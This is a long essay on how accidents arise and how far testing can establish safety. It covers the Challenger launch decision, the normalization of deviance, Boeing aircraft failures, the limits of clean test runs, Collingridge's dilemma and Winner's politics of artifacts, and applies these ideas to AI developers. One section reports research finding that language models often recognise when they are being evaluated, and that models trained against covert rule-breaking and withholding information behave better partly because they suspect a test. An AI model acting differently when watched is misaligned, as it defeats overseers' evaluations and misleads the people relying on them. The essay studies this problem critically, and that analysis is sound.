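The safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they must have seemed. Suppose that every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be:

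0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

A vehicle that dangerous would have produced NASA's record more than a third of the time. The engineers also had their analysis of the backup ring, but that analysis was wrong for a very cold launch.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about −1 °C at the launch site, colder than at any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard this the day before the launch and arranged a telephone conference for 8:15 p.m. eastern time. They chose the time themselves, because the ground crew would start fuelling after midnight and emptying the tank again would be expensive. This left them only a few hours to prepare their charts, and some of them wrote the recommendation without having seen the data.

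The thirty-four participants were in Utah, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. The engineers recommended against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But their own charts undermined this limit, because they included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30 °F and a record of damage on the warmest flight, at 75 °F. Some charts came from old presentations in which Thiokol had used the same data to recommend launching.

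Marshall's managers attacked the argument, some of them angrily. They would have to defend it to their superiors, and a 53 °F limit would apply to every later launch. Thiokol then left the call to talk privately. In Utah, a senior manager who knew little about the joint repeated Marshall's objections, and the engineers had no new data. Four managers reversed the recommendation and told NASA that Thiokol supported the launch.

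When Marshall asked whether anybody had anything to add, nobody spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers did not know that during the break people at the other two sites had expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's most senior decision maker had been listing the people he would need to call.

The decision depended on which side had to prove its case. NASA sensibly required quantitative evidence that a booster was safe before it could fly, but that night the managers demanded the same kind of evidence for not flying. The engineers had to show with numbers that the cold was dangerous, and they could not, because nobody had run enough tests at low temperatures. Vaughan thinks an engineer's hunch should have been enough to stop a launch, though she admits this is easier to see in retrospect.

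The engineers could have made a better case with the data they had. The discussion compared only the flights with damage, and those included warm and cold ones. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. By its count, which was narrower than the one above, all four launches at 63 °F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer launches. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be:

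(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033, or about 1 in 300

This figure is a little exaggerated, because the commission decided what counted as cold or warm after seeing the results. Even so, spending an hour plotting the data on graph paper might have produced the sort of argument the managers were asking for.

### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan traces *production pressure* at NASA to a political bargain. Congress lost its enthusiasm for space after the Moon landings, and NASA won support for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself by routinely carrying satellites and people into orbit. To do so, it had to fly often. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", which meant that the testing period was over. Engineers knew without being told that the schedule mattered, and from then on they could not interrupt it to run more tests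 on a part they doubted if the existing data indicated that the part was safe.

The people who worked on the boosters also had a *work-group culture*, shared beliefs about what counted as good work and as a good argument. They had inherited a respect for numbers from the Moon programme, and intuition did not count in a formal launch decision. Paperwork kept them at their desks in the evenings and at weekends, and completing every procedure convinced them that they had done everything they could for safety. Vaughan concludes that the trouble at NASA was conformity. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation.

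Her third mechanism is *structural secrecy*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the way an organisation's structure impedes safety information through ordinary division of labour and reporting up a hierarchy. It can happen without anyone hiding anything. During 1985 Thiokol's engineers grew more worried about the seals but kept recommending launches in the formal reviews, so the official record contained the recommendations and little of the worry. The break in the teleconference had the same effect within half an hour.

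Vaughan therefore rejects what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. "They thought it was safe to fly," she told the magazine Astronomy. She has good evidence. The engineers who objected that night had themselves recommended the earlier flights. Some of their colleagues favoured launching, but the commission did not call them to testify. The managers had cancelled launches before. If they had believed the morning was unsafe, they could have waited for a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 °F.

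### Whether this excuses the managers

Perrow objected to this explanation in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought Vaughan had emphasised culture when she should have emphasised power. On his reading, the engineers gave a warning and people with more authority overruled them, as often happens. Other critics have worried that the explanation leaves nobody to blame, because it treats everyone as conforming to a culture.

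Vaughan replies that power did matter, but that more senior people had used it decisively years earlier. NASA's leaders promised Congress more launches than their budget could support. They also put civilians on board, including the schoolteacher who died on Challenger, to make the shuttle look safe. Vaughan holds such leaders "irrevocably responsible for safety" because their decisions set the conditions in which everybody else works. The commission concentrated on middle managers at Marshall, and NASA replaced people, redesigned the joint and tightened its rules. Vaughan warned in 1997 that many of the organisational causes remained.

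Six years later NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and Sedlar and colleagues note that NASA had downgraded the problem only months before, from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". This strongly supports Vaughan, because if the managers had been the only problem in 1986, replacing them should have helped more than it did.

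Her evidence shows that the people in the teleconference didn't knowingly gamble, but it doesn't clear all of them, because people can also deserve blame for carelessness. The four managers in Utah knew that their own engineers objected, and they reversed the recommendation without new data. The afternoon window counts against them, because waiting a few hours would have done little harm. Their duty to prevent a disaster included making sure that they had sound reasons for believing the shuttle was safe.

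The engineers had a forward-looking responsibility too, and they had a year to act on it. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said that after the cold launch of January 1985 there was "no scramble to get temperature data". The lesson for designers is to treat the first unexpected result as the important one, and to write down before the next test what result would be bad enough to stop the project.

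### How good the evidence is beyond NASA

Researchers have since found the normalization of deviance in hospitals, oil refineries, railways and aircraft cockpits. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021 and reviewed 33 papers that applied the idea to dangerous industries. The papers described a similar cycle across these industries. Somebody takes a shortcut, usually under pressure to produce more, and when nothing bad happens, the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. Train drivers, for example, gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could run faster, which made the drivers more likely to pass a stop signal. New safety equipment could make the problem worse, because workers trusted it and skipped older precautions.

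The review covers 33 papers, but its evidence is weaker than that number might suggest. Twenty-one of the papers relied on data that others had collected, and many of the rest were case studies. One person did all the coding, and the team did not assess the quality of the papers. The team selected papers that already used the concept of normalisation of deviance, so the review shows how widely researchers apply it but cannot show how often organisations that normalise deviance go on to have accidents. Sedlar and colleagues say that their model is untested and call for experiments. Healthcare also looks different from the other industries, as only 3 of the 14 healthcare papers discussed people growing used to risk, compared with 8 of the 9 on energy and process industries.

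### The same process in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues overstate the strength of this review when they cite it as consistent evidence from every sector it covered. They argue that companies developing advanced AI are prone to the same drift, regardless of what their models can do, and that a company could follow all its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. They look for four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight.

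For the last of these, their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. During development, engineers gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not stop it. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. The case fits Vaughan's theory imperfectly. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode them, which is closer to Perrow's view of Challenger.

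AI companies resemble Boeing in that they write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues also argue that each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next one. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was at NASA, because the shuttle that flew on the 25th mission was at least of the same design as the one on the 24th, while a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who have left AI companies and publicly complained that the companies put products before safety.

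Barkett and colleagues' most serious claim is that people in AI companies who argue for caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. They mostly cite general writings about AI races for this, the oldest from 2014. Vaughan could read the minutes and memos, but no outsider has comparable records of how an AI company decided to release a model. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence and that the full record appears only after a disaster. They also admit that an odd result is harder to recognise in an AI model than in a rubber ring, and that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that the danger is real.

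They recommend that a model should move to each wider stage of release only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. The people who can halt a release should not report to those who want to ship it, and managers should have to answer safety objections in writing. At Thiokol, this last rule would have forced the four managers to explain what had changed during the break.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions from a wider set of disasters. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes.) They describe six lessons that AI developers have failed to learn. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, rush constantly, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators or users to take the blame. One of their examples of discouraging bad news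 is Silicon Valley Bank. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in the model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

Critics complain that AI developers treat a good score on a safety test as proof that a product is safe, when safety also depends on who uses the product and for what. One healthcare program used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Its developers had worried about bias, but the program still underestimated how much care Black patients needed, because American hospitals spend less on them than on other patients with the same conditions.

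Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company can install a safety culture the way it installs software. Appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. They use the Challenger disaster to show that permission to object is not enough, though they simplify the case by saying that engineers repeatedly warned about the cold. In Vaughan's account, almost everyone saw the cold as a weak signal until the evening before the launch.

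Kroll and colleagues take a more promising example from the technology industry. Some companies give each online service an "error budget", a limit on how much it may fail. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. This works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. But a company loses its own customers when its service is down. Kroll and colleagues accept that where the harm falls on other people, a company may need regulation to make it keep such a promise.

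### Learning or drifting?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies that change their safety policies are learning or normalising deviance. Researchers would collect every published version of the policies, record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the dates of the changes with those of other events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new evidence about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the rules should loosen over time, changes should follow competitors' moves, and clauses that allow for competition should become more firmly established.

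Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A complete rewrite of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

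Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and everyone may be worse off. Critics say a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, which is when Anthropic's promise now lapses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The rewrite looks more like drift than learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. The central rule became looser, and the new condition refers to competitors rather than to evidence that the models were less dangerous than the company had feared. However, one revision proves little, and the test is flawed because AI companies release models and publish safety findings so often that almost any change will come soon after both.

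Anthropic also differed from Thiokol, whose engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved, because it changed its rule openly and gave a reason that other people can dispute. In that respect the change is closer to the bargain that NASA's leaders struck with Congress. Anthropic's leaders were deciding how to survive among competitors, and the staff who test the next model will have to work under that decision.

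## The view that designers cannot know enough in advance

The engineers in Vaughan's account misread evidence that was already in their files. John Downer studies accidents that even an honest and unhurried team would have had. He draws on the work of sociologists who study how scientists and engineers come to accept something as a fact. They hold that a test result alone cannot establish how a machine will perform, because somebody has to judge whether the test was enough like real use.

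### Judging whether a test resembles use

The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined this judgment in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The American air force could fire missiles without warheads across the Pacific and measure where they landed, but it could not test them on the route over the North Pole to the Soviet Union, where the earth's uneven gravity would affect them differently. An article in The New York Review of Books called one resulting worry "the bias factor". Bias is the distance between the centre of a group of impacts and the target. If ten missiles land within 100 metres of one another, but the middle of the group is 400 metres from the silo they were aimed at, they are very consistent but all miss. Engineers can correct a bias that they see on the test range, but they cannot measure one that would appear only on a route the missiles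 have never flown.

MacKenzie noticed that two very different groups had the most doubts about missile accuracy. One had designed and tested the guidance systems and knew how many assumptions lay behind the published figures. The other was made up of outsiders who favoured a rival weapon, such as Barry Goldwater, a supporter of bombers who made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. The people with the fewest doubts were committed to the missiles but relied on other people's reports about them. MacKenzie graphed uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is made, and called the dip in the middle, where this last group falls, the *certainty trough*.

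A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph puts two different sources of doubt on one axis. An engineer's doubts come from familiarity with the tests, while Goldwater's came at least partly from his politics. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the more useful half of the graph. Managers who decide whether to launch a product usually work from summaries, so they are likely to be surer of it than the people who tested it.

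*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes a case in which the choice of test became a political matter. The American missile-defence system is designed to destroy an incoming warhead by hitting it with an interceptor. In the early tests, the defenders knew when the target would arrive and from which direction. The target carried a beacon or a satellite-navigation transmitter, and the decoys looked quite different from it to the interceptor's sensor. Even so, only one of three attempts in 1999 and 2000 hit the target. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's test director, told Congress that the engineers had planned these flights to learn from them, and that even three hits could not have justified deploying the system.

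The next administration deployed it anyway, arguing in part that engineers would learn by operating it. Spinardi found that deployment instead hindered learning. After a series of failures, the agency in charge needed successes to show Congress and the public, so it made the tests less demanding.

In "Unruly Technology" (1988), Brian Wynne argued that experts make uncertain judgments in situations that the rules do not quite cover, even when the technology is running normally. Researchers see this when they watch experts at work, but to the public the experts appear to follow rules. Perrow's complaint about accident investigations therefore applies to broken rules too, because an investigator who looks for them will nearly always find some.

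### The aircraft that lost its roof

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin roof and walls tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer (2010) used this flight as the main example in *Anatomy of a Disaster*.

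Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent exactly this. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack reached a strap, it would change direction, and the skin would flap open and let the air out without weakening the rest of the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and Boeing tested it in two ways:

- Engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, to imitate a broken engine blade, which they thought would cause the worst damage. The skin flapped open as they had predicted.
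- They pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected an aircraft to make in its lifetime. No major cracks appeared.

Unlike the test fuselage, the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flown in warm, salty air, and had metal sheets whose glue had not bonded properly. Salt water seeped into the gaps, and the corrosion strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could grow from invisible to 40 inches long between inspections.

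Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that happens because an engineering belief turns out to be false although people had good reasons to hold it. In this case the belief came from laboratory work on metal fatigue. Fatigue is much harder to predict in a real aircraft, with its rivet holes, scratches and changing loads, and one trade journal called managing it "akin to necromancy". Inspectors cannot see fatigue until a crack is about a millimetre long.

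Perrow's normal accidents come from small failures that combine. Each failure at Three Mile Island was of a familiar kind, and engineers learned nothing new about valves from it. On the Aloha flight a single structure gave way, so Perrow's theory would class the accident as a component failure and therefore preventable, but Downer thinks nobody could have foreseen it. He also expects epistemic accidents to recur, because every aircraft of the same design depends on the same false belief, whereas the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never recur. In 1954, for example, a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Four months later another broke up from the same cause, metal fatigue at the corners of the square windows. Engineers can learn a great deal from epistemic accidents, and Downer expects more of them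 where a design or material is new.

Downer admits that other explanations of the Aloha accident are possible. Federal investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, and the airline replied that it had followed every rule and that its practice was typical. His own account also has a difficulty, because the industry had long known that some early 737s had fuselage faults that made the skin crack. Yet when Boeing later tested an old airframe, it used one that was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. That choice is easier to criticise than the belief that cracks grow slowly, which may have been reasonable.

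Downer answers that his argument does not depend on Aloha, because if even the best engineering knowledge can be wrong, some accidents must result from reasonable mistakes. This is convincing, but it does not show how many accidents are of this kind, and Downer accepts that organisational errors may cause most accidents.

### How much a clean test proves

Even when a test closely resembles use, it proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that *N* test runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *N* clean runs, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

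(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers run the system a million times a day, there could be up to about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the engineer cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the engineer would need about three million clean runs.

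Aviation rules are far stricter. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure:

3,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 342,000 years for one aircraft

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, using assumptions about how the parts fail and whether a backup fails independently. If an assumption is false, as Boeing's assumption about cracks was, the figure can be wrong by a large factor, and checking the calculation will not reveal the error.

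The formula also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If a hospital booking agent handles three thousand tidy, typed requests without failure, that shows little about how it will deal with a confused caller who gives two different dates of birth. Someone still has to judge whether the test resembles real use, and more runs of the same kind do not help with that judgment.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

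By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build a machine as reliable as a modern airliner, or at least know that they have. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer accepts the reasoning and asks how the aviation industry does it. He thinks the answer lies mostly in the industry's history of changing designs slowly and learning from every accident, including crashes that killed many people. Manufacturers were slow to adopt composite materials, despite the obvious advantages, because they had decades of experience with how aluminium ages and none with how composites do. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

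This method works only if the next aircraft resembles the last one. Downer concludes that other industries cannot copy aviation's calculations and expect the same results, and applies this warning to nuclear power. A country with a few dozen reactors gathers experience much more slowly than an industry with thousands of similar aircraft, and it could not tolerate hundreds of meltdowns in order to learn from them.

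A long safety record also has to be maintained. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found the accident more ominous than its small toll might suggest, because simple, preventable errors in manufacture or maintenance hardly ever endanger airliners.

AI developers change their designs quickly, and the leading companies replace their best models within months. They do better on service records, at least in quantity, because a popular model could reach three million runs in a day. But a record is useful only if someone notices the failures. Everybody knows when an airliner crashes, whereas a subtle mistake in a computer program or in advice about a medicine may never be noticed, or may be noticed only long after the company has withdrawn the model.

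Experience with ordinary software supports this view. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, argues that engineers can make software reliable only by using it and correcting the errors that emerge, and that even a slight change in conditions may reveal new ones. A developer could imitate aviation by keeping one well-understood model in service for years in hospitals and power networks while it tried newer models on less dangerous work. The hospitals would then have a less capable model than customers of competing developers, which is roughly the disadvantage airlines accepted by keeping aluminium.

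### Collingridge's dilemma

Learning from accidents is of little use if nobody can change the technology by the time they happen. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists what a society needs at that stage besides knowledge, including technical skill, legal authority and political support.

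Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's reply to it. He assumed that decision makers would often be wrong, and advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. He called the expense of applying a remedy the *control cost*. It tends to be low when a technology comes in many small units with little money invested in each, and when people have maintained some alternatives. It tends to be high when a project takes years to build and needs a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure. He found these warning signs in nuclear power stations, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. A drawback of his advice is that small units give up economies of scale.

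Collingridge also described a *hedging circle*, in which expanding a technology can create the demand that seems to justify the expansion. Electricity planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. He thought competition made matters worse, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring others.

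Some decisions about AI are easy to reverse by this standard. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, but it cannot do so once it has published the model's weights. The control cost also depends on the customer. A hospital that keeps its old booking system and a few clerks who can use it can drop a faulty AI agent the same day. If it has dismissed the clerks and stopped maintaining the old system, it may have to keep using an agent it knows is unreliable.

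Collingridge's answer has weaknesses. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted to involve the people a technology affects but did not explain how to identify them, or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. His advice is also hard to reconcile with Downer's explanation of air safety, which depends on a design so well established that manufacturers are reluctant to leave it. The two are partly compatible, because an industry can stick to familiar designs and still be able to stop using any one of them. Regulators can, for example, ground one type of airliner while the others keep flying.

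*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions whether the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power still hold. The assumption about knowledge was never quite true. As Genus and Stirling explain, designers who do not know how a particular technology will fail may still know how similar decisions have turned out. For example, nobody could have described the first accident of a new kind of reactor in advance, but it was clear that the reactor would be expensive to abandon.

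### Whether tests of AI models resemble use

Unlike a fuselage, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed a model acting as an agent. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, which are unlikely to be worse at the task.

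This matters because models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the researchers could not say how much.

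Suppose a model recognises 90% of its 3,000 test runs as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 runs are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the developer would not know which ones they are. By the earlier arithmetic, the plausible failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At that rate, a system that runs a million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

Tests of ability also have problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, with automatic tests to check each solution. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software developers screened the problems, and AI companies competed on it for well over a year. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.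 OpenAI found that at least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

The faulty tests made models look worse than they were, and the leaked problems made them look better. Nobody could have worked out the size of either error from the scores. The 82 problems are about 16% of the set, so a flawless programmer who had never seen them might have scored only 84%, while a model that remembered the expected answers could have earned points that the programmer missed. Even if these errors were corrected, tidy problems with automatic marking might not resemble a programmer's job, in which customers often don't know what they want.

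OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing faults in a test that companies used to advertise their models, since companies usually have an incentive not to. Marres and Stark observe in *Put to the Test* that tests now serve as marketing and as a form of governance. A developer learns most from a test that its model fails, but customers and regulators want to see passes. Missile defence had the same problem once the interceptors were in their silos.

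Developers can avoid some of these problems by first releasing a model to a small group and observing what happens. This gives them evidence from real use, so for that group they do not have to judge how closely a test resembles real use, although later customers may differ. However, the early users are taking part in an experiment, even if no one has told them.

### When ignorance is an excuse

Downer foresaw that companies might use his idea to escape blame, and he had no rule for identifying which accidents really are blameless. He noted that nobody punishes scientists when a theory about cancer turns out to be wrong. This comparison helps designers less than it seems to, because researchers who try a cancer treatment on patients need their consent and have to stop if it does harm. Passengers and users seldom get either protection unless a regulator insists on it.

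It would be fairer to judge designers by what they knew about the limits of their own knowledge. Before 1954, the Comet's designers could reasonably believe that its windows were safe. After the first crash, Comets carried passengers again before anyone knew why the aircraft had broken up. The people who allowed this did not know about the windows either, but they knew that an unexplained fault had destroyed an airliner, so their ignorance excuses them much less.

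The duty to find out is stronger when a mistake could hurt many people and the missing test is cheap. Thiokol had a year to test its seals in the cold. Boeing could not have tried every mixture of age, climate and faulty glue, but it could have looked for a badly bonded airframe from a salty coast. Even where no test could settle the matter, designers control how many people they expose to the risk and whether they can withdraw the product, so they still have a duty to prevent harm.

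AI developers now have published evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested and that respected benchmarks can be wrong. A company can therefore no longer claim that it was reasonable to treat evaluations that found no problems as proof that a model would behave safely in use. It might still have an excuse for a failure that nobody had imagined.

Within the company, the certainty trough affects who deserves the blame. An evaluator who reports "no dangerous actions in 3,000 runs" ought to add that the true rate could still be one in a thousand, and that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A manager who reads that warning and approves a million uses a day cannot later claim not to have known. If the evaluator omits the warning, the evaluator bears some of the blame, but a manager who never asked how closely the tests resembled actual use is still partly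 to blame.

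## The view that designers build values into technology

A machine can work exactly as its designers expected and still leave some people much worse off. Langdon Winner thought that most people who discussed technology missed this because they treated machines as neutral tools and considered only whether people used them well or badly. He argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that choosing a design can itself be a political act. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, including those in factories as well as parliaments.

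Langdon Winner made two separate claims. The first is that a design can settle a dispute in favour of one side, in cases where engineers could have built the thing differently. The second is that a few technologies leave no such choice, because adopting them means accepting a particular form of authority.

### Low bridges and hard tomatoes

Winner's best-known example of a design that settles a dispute is a set of about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, outside New York City. Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, oversaw them. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which says that he wanted the bridges low to keep buses off his parkways. This would make it harder for poor and Black New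 Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, to reach Jones Beach, his public park. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway to the beach.

The tomato harvester is a less sinister case. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cuts down the whole plant and shakes off the fruit, so agricultural researchers also bred tomatoes tough enough to survive the shaking, though they tasted worse. The machine saved about $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000. If the estimated saving left out that price, a grower had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons to earn the money back, which few small farms could do. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

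As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the inventors of a plot. He argued that agricultural research at American public universities had favoured large farming businesses for decades, so the researchers saw a machine that suited those businesses as plain progress. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university for spending taxes on projects that helped a handful of private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would force it to give up all research with any practical use.

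Winner thought that later decisions about a machine's features could matter just as much as the decision whether to build it. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester, for example, changed its effect on the balance of wealth in California farming. Like Collingridge, he thought people have the most freedom to choose early on, before investment and habit lock in the arrangement, but he stressed that the people involved then have very unequal power.

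### Technologies that come with a chain of command

Friedrich Engels defended a version of Winner's other claim in 1872, against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. He wrote that workers who owned a cotton mill would still have to keep the hours set by the steam engine and obey whoever coordinated the work. Plato had made a similar point about ships, which seem to need one captain and an obedient crew at sea.

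Winner found such arguments vague. He asked whether a technology requires a form of authority or is only well suited to one, and whether that authority extends only to the people who run the technology or to everybody. The atom bomb requires a strict chain of command among those who handle it, under any form of government. Supporters of solar power made a weaker claim about society as a whole, that small, scattered installations suit a democracy but do not guarantee one.

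Winner worried that nuclear power might affect life outside the plants as well as inside them. If power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, terrorists might steal some, and governments would have a reason to vet workers, tap telephones and use informers. Russell Ayres, who had studied the legal consequences, thought that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming. Winner said some supporters of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to believe that better reactors and waste systems would solve its social problems.

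The claim is convincing for the bomb but less so for most of the other examples. On the aircraft carriers the Berkeley researchers studied, any sailor could call off a landing, so a ship can work without an unquestioning crew. Ayres's warning was a prediction about how frightened officials would behave, which depends on the officials and the courts as well as on the plutonium. Winner conceded that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. He was more persuasive in arguing that once a plant is running, anyone who asks for more liberty or equality is likely to be told that this is "no way to run a railroad".

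### What designers assume about users

In "The De-Scription of Technical Objects" (1992), Madeleine Akrich argued that designers imagine users with particular tastes, skills and motives, and then build a product that works for those people. She called the result a *script*. It includes what a user has to do and who is supposed to supply the electricity and make repairs.

Akrich's evidence came from what Nova (2009), in *Akrich about scripts*, calls "third world electrification". One of her cases was a lighting kit made up of a solar panel, a battery and a lamp. To make the kit reliable, the designers used wires of fixed length and non-standard plugs, so that buyers could not interfere with the connections. They in effect assumed a careless owner, a room of the right size and a technician within reach. The kit was harder to use for people with larger rooms, who could not simply buy a longer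 wire.

*Theory and Description*, a text on technology and agency, compares technical objects with film scripts, which provide a framework but still need someone to perform them, sometimes with unpredictable results. Users do not have to follow the script. A buyer may, for example, cut off the plug and twist the wires together. Akrich therefore compares the user the designer imagined with the actual users, and looks closely at where they differ.

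Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who worked with Akrich, studied how people hand over moral work to objects. People ought to shut the door behind them in winter, but they forget. The owner of a building can put up a notice, pay a porter, or fit a hydraulic door closer, which does the porter's job without wages. Latour called this *delegation*, and he complained that sociologists had left such objects out of their explanations of what keeps people in order. He also noticed that designers had failed to consider some users. In an article published under the name Jim Johnson, he wrote that stiff door closers "discriminate against very little and very old persons", and against anyone with their arms full of packages.

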